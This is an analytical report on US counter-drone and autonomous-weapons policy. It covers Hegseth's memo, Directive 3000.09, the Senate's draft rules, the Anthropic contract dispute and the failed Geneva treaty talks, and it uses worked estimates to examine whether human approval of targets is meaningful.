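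The change may be only an administrative correction. The general counsel's office still receives the reviews, and a fielding review may still take place even though the sentence about it was removed. But if the deputy would have acted as an independent check, the new route is weaker, because the adviser belongs to the organisation responsible for getting counter-drone weapons to troops. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change to Vincent.

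### How much checking is worth the wait

Hegseth's case for speed is strong where attacks are frequent. Suppose a front-line base suffers one harmful drone attack a week, and a new weapon would stop half of them. During a 90-day review, the base would suffer about six attacks that the weapon could have stopped. At a US base that averages one harmful attack every four years, the number would be about 0.03. If a mistaken shot does as much harm as an attack, the review would have to prevent about six mistaken shots at the front-line base to be worthwhile, but only one for every 32 bases like the American one.

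Commanders who weigh the two risks should therefore reach different answers in different places. The memo is right to ask them to weigh both, but its ten-day target for legal reviews and its rule about signed refusals apply everywhere. ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no matching rule that officials must explain an approval or report one that leads to a mistaken shot, so an official who wants to avoid trouble has good reason to approve.

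Past delays also had causes that a faster legal review would not remove. Senior commanders refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones. A signed explanation might have drawn attention to the shortage sooner, but it would not have supplied the equipment. GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up its weapons programmes, so a new set of deadlines may not fix slow buying.

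Two of the shortcuts could make identification worse. The first is the lighter treatment of passive sensors. A sensor can supply the label that leads someone to shoot, as apparently happened with the Ukrainian Switchblade. Reviewers who look only at the weapon would miss that kind of failure.

The second is the ban on repeated safety reviews. It saves time when two services buy the same laser for the same job. But software changes often, and a small update to how a system classifies tracks could alter which aircraft it flags as hostile. The rule allows another review after a material change that creates new risk, but officials may not treat such an update as material. A test in empty desert is also weak evidence of how safe the same weapon would be beside an airport, and officials would have to recognise that this is a different use.

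Faster access to radio frequencies could help troops identify friendly drones if officials coordinate it well. The memo supports Spectrum Strike, an AI-enabled program that automates approvals and is meant to keep users from interfering with one another. A current record of which friendly drones are using which channel would help troops who often jam their own drones, as happens in Ukraine. Approving more jammers sooner without such coordination could make identification harder.

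Under one of the five principles in Hegseth's memo, a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training. This is a better measure than the number of drones shipped, but some evidence suggests the military does not yet meet it. The Senate committee, which supports buying more drones, complained of "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons in American training and doctrine. The Pentagon's testing office had meanwhile lost most of its staff. At Fort Hancock, soldiers had a working laser but had not heard about the border agency's drone.

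Price targets may also discourage companies from including identification equipment. A hypothetical $300 transponder would add a tenth to the price of a $3,000 drone, or $60 million for 200,000 of them. That is small compared with a $54.6 billion request, but a company competing on price would reduce its chance of winning by including one. If the Pentagon wants cheap drones to carry identification equipment, it will probably have to require this of every competitor.

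### The mode a drone will use

MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon describes the Drone Dominance purchases as "AI-enabled". The term could cover anything from drones that follow a target the pilot has locked to drones that find targets on their own, and purchase records might not show which kind was bought.

Replicator's purchases included the Switchblade 600, the Altius-600, and software from seven companies to support autonomy and command. Purchase records could show how many drones and software licences the Pentagon bought, but not whether a brigade would let the software choose a target. That decision may change from one mission to the next.

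The size of an order is also weak evidence that a military expects software to take over from pilots. If 1,000 pilots each flew ten one-way drones a day, they would use up 200,000 in 20 days with a person steering every one. A plan to launch thousands at the same moment would be much stronger evidence, because the military could not find enough pilots to steer them all, but purchasing records seldom include launch plans.

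Some purchases reveal more about human control. Buying a spool of fibre-optic cable is good evidence that the buyer expects a pilot to steer the drone for as long as the cable is intact. A drone with no radio or cable must fly without a pilot steering it. Most of the drones the Pentagon is buying are between these cases, with both a radio link and an onboard computer. A software update could later let such a drone choose targets, and the budget might show only another payment for software.

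## Rules on human judgment and the arguments about them

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. If a software update let an American attack drone choose its own targets, the directive would require the military to test the drone again and probably to get approval from three senior officials before using it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

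### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers must build every weapon covered by the directive so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Klare (2023) noted in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the 2023 revision again left this phrase undefined. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since a gun that stops missiles needs a different kind of supervision from a drone over a town. But a rule this flexible is hard to break, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a weapon complies.

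Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and training must cover the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. The Pentagon introduced that standard in 2012, and the Patriot crews of 2003 would hardly have met it.

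Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Any change to how the weapon operates, including one caused by machine learning, requires more tests, and testers could struggle to keep up. If a drone's recognition software changed every week and testers wanted 300 failure-free trials of each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1%, they would need 15,600 trials a year.

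Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". (The Department of Defense's 2012 version did not allow anyone to waive the legal review.)

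The main exemption from senior review covers supervised weapons used for local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles, provided they target equipment, not people. Breaking Defense describes a similar exemption in the 2023 text for supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles. The 2012 version also exempted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

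These exemptions depend on what a weapon is meant to hit. A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at missiles is meant to hit equipment, yet Patriots killed three airmen in 2003 because the system reported missiles where there were none. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and approval, including a legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that this review should now take no more than ten days for counter-drone weapons. But the officials whose main job is to question a weapon's autonomy may never review systems like the Patriot, the type of weapon with the best-documented record of misidentifying friendly aircraft.

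The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire, which probably includes fibre-optic drones that a pilot steers until impact. That exclusion makes sense. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as the monitoring system that reportedly marked the Ukrainian Switchblade as hostile, and this is harder to defend. Just Security warns that future autonomy may lie mostly in the network connecting weapons, which would make any policy written around the individual weapon harder to apply.

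The directive also binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out in a review with Human Rights Watch. It did not bind the border officers who fired a borrowed military laser at party balloons near El Paso, because they worked for a different department.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

American policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, though news reports have often said that it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive in 2023, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

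NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive, which allows a supervised weapon to select and engage targets while an operator only watches.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports a more careful statement from an official, who said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may well be true of current practice, but the Pentagon could change that practice without breaking the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied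 deploying one.

Military planners are already considering completely autonomous systems. In April 2026 the military made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on choosing targets. According to Bloomberg, a chapter about the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them. The chapter is evidence of what planners expect, not of what crews may do now.

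Outsiders have few ways to check how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. It would not discuss its senior reviews with DefenseScoop (2023). Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver. Those reports go to congressional committees, so the public may never see them.

For an audit published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the department adopted in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system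 after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The answers are still worrying, because a supervisor without reliable information about how a system performs in the field has little basis for deciding when to distrust it.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December no updated text was public, and there were no public reports that the Pentagon had finished one.

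The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not.

The memorandum suggests what a new version of the directive might contain. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and to review the directive every year. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An automatic battery watched by an operator could meet that definition without anyone approving targets beforehand. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

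The revision may still keep the phrase. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He would rather have Congress write the central role of a person into law.

### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which is separate from the spending bills. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a Democratic proposal that the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft regulates these weapons but leaves the Pentagon free to buy them, because the committee wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

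The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. NOTUS says the draft fails to explain what that judgment would look like. The phrase itself doesn't explain it, but the draft also sets several practical conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets.

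It is unclear how these conditions would apply to a drone that has lost its link. The Harpy in its autonomous mode would fail if supervision has to be continuous, but nearly any weapon would pass if an operator can supervise by setting limits before launch. The requirement to keep records would also be difficult to meet with one-way attack drones, whose memory may not survive the impact.

The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision, because it would supply the near-miss figures that accident inquiries lack. That would depend on crews reporting honestly and having no reason to fear punishment for it.

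The Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for testing. The bill would also give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The independent office would then become more important, because a command created to put these weapons into service would have an interest in passing them.

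The committee's draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. None of these rules had become law by early October, when the contents of the final act were still undecided. It is unclear what happened to the autonomy provisions after that.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

While Congress debated general rules, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set its own. It refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in February and March 2026 it responded to the refusal with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

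The two positions conflict because American law and policy do not ban autonomous weapons. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use of its product therefore agrees to its use in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's directive.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official was discussing the directive generally, but the principle supports the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Voters can hold a government to account for how it fights, but they have no such power over a company. Commanders also cannot base plans on software that its maker might restrict during a war.

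However, a manufacturer often knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and if it thinks the product is unfit for a purpose, refusing to sell it for that purpose is an ordinary precaution. Being legally responsible for a weapon doesn't enable a commander to predict what it will do. Accountability is a good reason to let the government make the final decision about its weapons, but it doesn't mean every supplier must take part.

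A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped software from proposing targets at a high rate, so long as a person approved them. NOTUS reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people could have worked on them at once.

The June memorandum directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. A company could presumably still refuse to sell its software to the military, but keeping control of the software after a sale would be much harder.

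### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even if each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only about 28%.

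The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, and about 100 states supported binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's resistance. The United States and Israel also opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

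The parties settled for a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be binding. Government experts will recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She has a point, since a decade of talks had produced no earlier agreement to draft anything. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked negotiations in November can also block a binding text in 2028.

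The United States does not support a ban and argues that the technology could reduce civilian deaths. Instead, it has promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. China's position is less clear. Khaama Press does not name China among the opponents, but its list gives only examples, and a government that accepts talks may still reject limits on its own weapons.

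The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The treaty would presumably let navies keep the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles. A developer says ten Ukrainian quadcopters were sent to destroy everything they met, and the treaty would ban such weapons on both grounds.

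The ICRC also pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. That is more states than are party to the convention. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

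### Speed, jamming and the enemy's weapons

The usual military argument for autonomy is that people are too slow and radio links too fragile. The argument about speed is very strong for missile defence but much weaker for attack. A force that launches drones at a supply depot chooses when to attack and can normally spend an hour selecting targets before take-off.

Jamming is a better argument for autonomous attack drones. Neither a fibre-optic cable nor software that holds a chosen target helps a drone find a mobile launcher 60 km away whose position nobody knows. For that mission, a commander has to choose between a weapon that searches by itself and no attack, and not attacking can lead to deaths if the launcher then fires.

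Supporters also point to what adversaries are doing. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of this because American forces will have to respond to it. An enemy's autonomous drones are a much stronger reason to build faster defences than to build autonomous attack drones, since destroying a swarm in flight and searching a town for vehicles are different tasks, with different risks to bystanders.

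### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

The US government argued in a March 2018 paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. This is quite possible, since software does not get tired, and people were directly responsible for the shots that *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets and probably for the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait.

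But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 4% of attacks and software does so in 2%. If the software allows the same force to make 300 attacks a day instead of 100, mistakes rise from four to six a day. Supporters could answer that the extra attacks shorten the war or replace heavier bombardment, but they would need evidence for that. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related concern, warning in NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

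A fair comparison would also have to test people and software in the same situations. Software that is better than a tired gunner at recognising tanks in a desert may do worse than the same gunner in a village full of tractors. No public trial appears to have compared them this way under combat conditions, so the claim that machines err less remains a reasonable hypothesis.

Some critics have objections that better software with a lower error rate would not answer. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, for example, says that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her objection applies fully only when a machine selects people as targets, and barely applies to a gun that shoots down an unmanned missile. The ICRC makes roughly the same distinction.

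### Who answers for an attack

Under the law of war, people who plan an attack have to distinguish military targets from civilians and weigh the expected harm. To do that, they must foresee, at least roughly, what the weapon will hit. The ICRC therefore objects to unpredictable weapons even when they are accurate on average.

The Pentagon replies that a commander is always responsible. This identifies who is accountable, but it can be unfair if the commander could not have known what would happen. In Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be legally responsible if the swarm unlawfully attacked a single vehicle.

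Commanders already accept uncertainty. An artillery officer who fires at a road junction does not know exactly who will be there when the shells land. The law can judge the decision to fire by what the officer knew or should have found out. Under the same approach, it would be wrong to launch an autonomous weapon into a place where nobody could reasonably predict what it would do. The commander would be accountable for the launch and could not escape blame by pointing to the software.

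### Approval in name only

Bode and Watts's study, Hawley's account of Patriot and the experiments on automation bias all give reasons to doubt that requiring a person to approve each target is as simple a safeguard as it looks.

A record of rejected targets is not enough to prove human control either. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and an inattentive operator rejects 5% at random. The log will show 50 rejections, which looks like careful review, but on average only one of the 20 wrong targets will be among them.

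Defenders of nominal approval can argue that it still slows an attack down and records who approved it. These benefits are modest, and nominal approval may also do harm if it encourages commanders to trust the result or makes a junior operator take the blame for a choice he or she had no time to examine. Approval also depends on accurate information. American forces hit an Iranian girls' school in 2026, reportedly because outdated data labelled the building a military facility. A person who approved that target from the same data would probably have made the same mistake.

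### Testing "meaningful human control"

Many states want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, says 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain uses it alongside "appropriate human oversight", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Just Security considers meaningful human control as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase. Asking the same practical questions about two very different weapons helps show whether it could work as a rule.

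| | Missile battery in automatic mode | Drone group sent after a tank formation |
|---|---|---|
| Can people predict what it will attack? | Usually, unless it misclassifies an aircraft | While the tanks stay together |
| Can someone examine each target? | Perhaps for a slow drone; hardly for a ballistic missile | Only with a working link and few requests at once |
| What can they limit beforehand? | Zones, target types and time in automatic mode | Area, target types, flight time and number of attacks |
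| Can someone stop it? | Yes, if they notice within seconds | Not after a lost link, unless it is programmed to break off |

The phrase "meaningful control" does not by itself let a regulator tell a well-run missile battery from a dangerous one. If it means that a person must examine every target, a treaty requiring it would forbid batteries that defend against ballistic missiles, which most governments accept. If it means only that people set limits in advance and can abort an engagement, those batteries would be allowed, but so would the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

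For slow targets, which leave time for a decision, a more detailed rule could have inspectors plant false tracks in a crew's exercises and count how many the crew catches. A crew that caught 29 out of 29 would have shown, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most about one in ten. No crew could do this reliably in ten seconds, so the rule for ballistic missiles would have to cover the system's settings. It might allow automatic fire only when commanders expect an attack, require a second radar to confirm the track, and ensure the crew always knows which mode the system is in. Either of the last two measures might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

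The drone group needs a limit on how old the last human judgment can be. Suppose tanks can scatter at 30 km/h in any direction. Twenty minutes after someone last saw them, they could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after five minutes it is only about 20 square kilometres. If there is one civilian vehicle in each square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of them for tanks, searching the whole area would produce about three mistakes after 20 minutes but only 0.2 after five.

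A treaty could turn this into a maximum time and area for each type of target, with tighter limits near towns and looser ones at sea. Inspectors would struggle to verify the time limit, because an army could change it overnight in software. Commanders would also dislike it, because a drone would have to stop searching when its time ran out, even if the tanks it was looking for were nearby.
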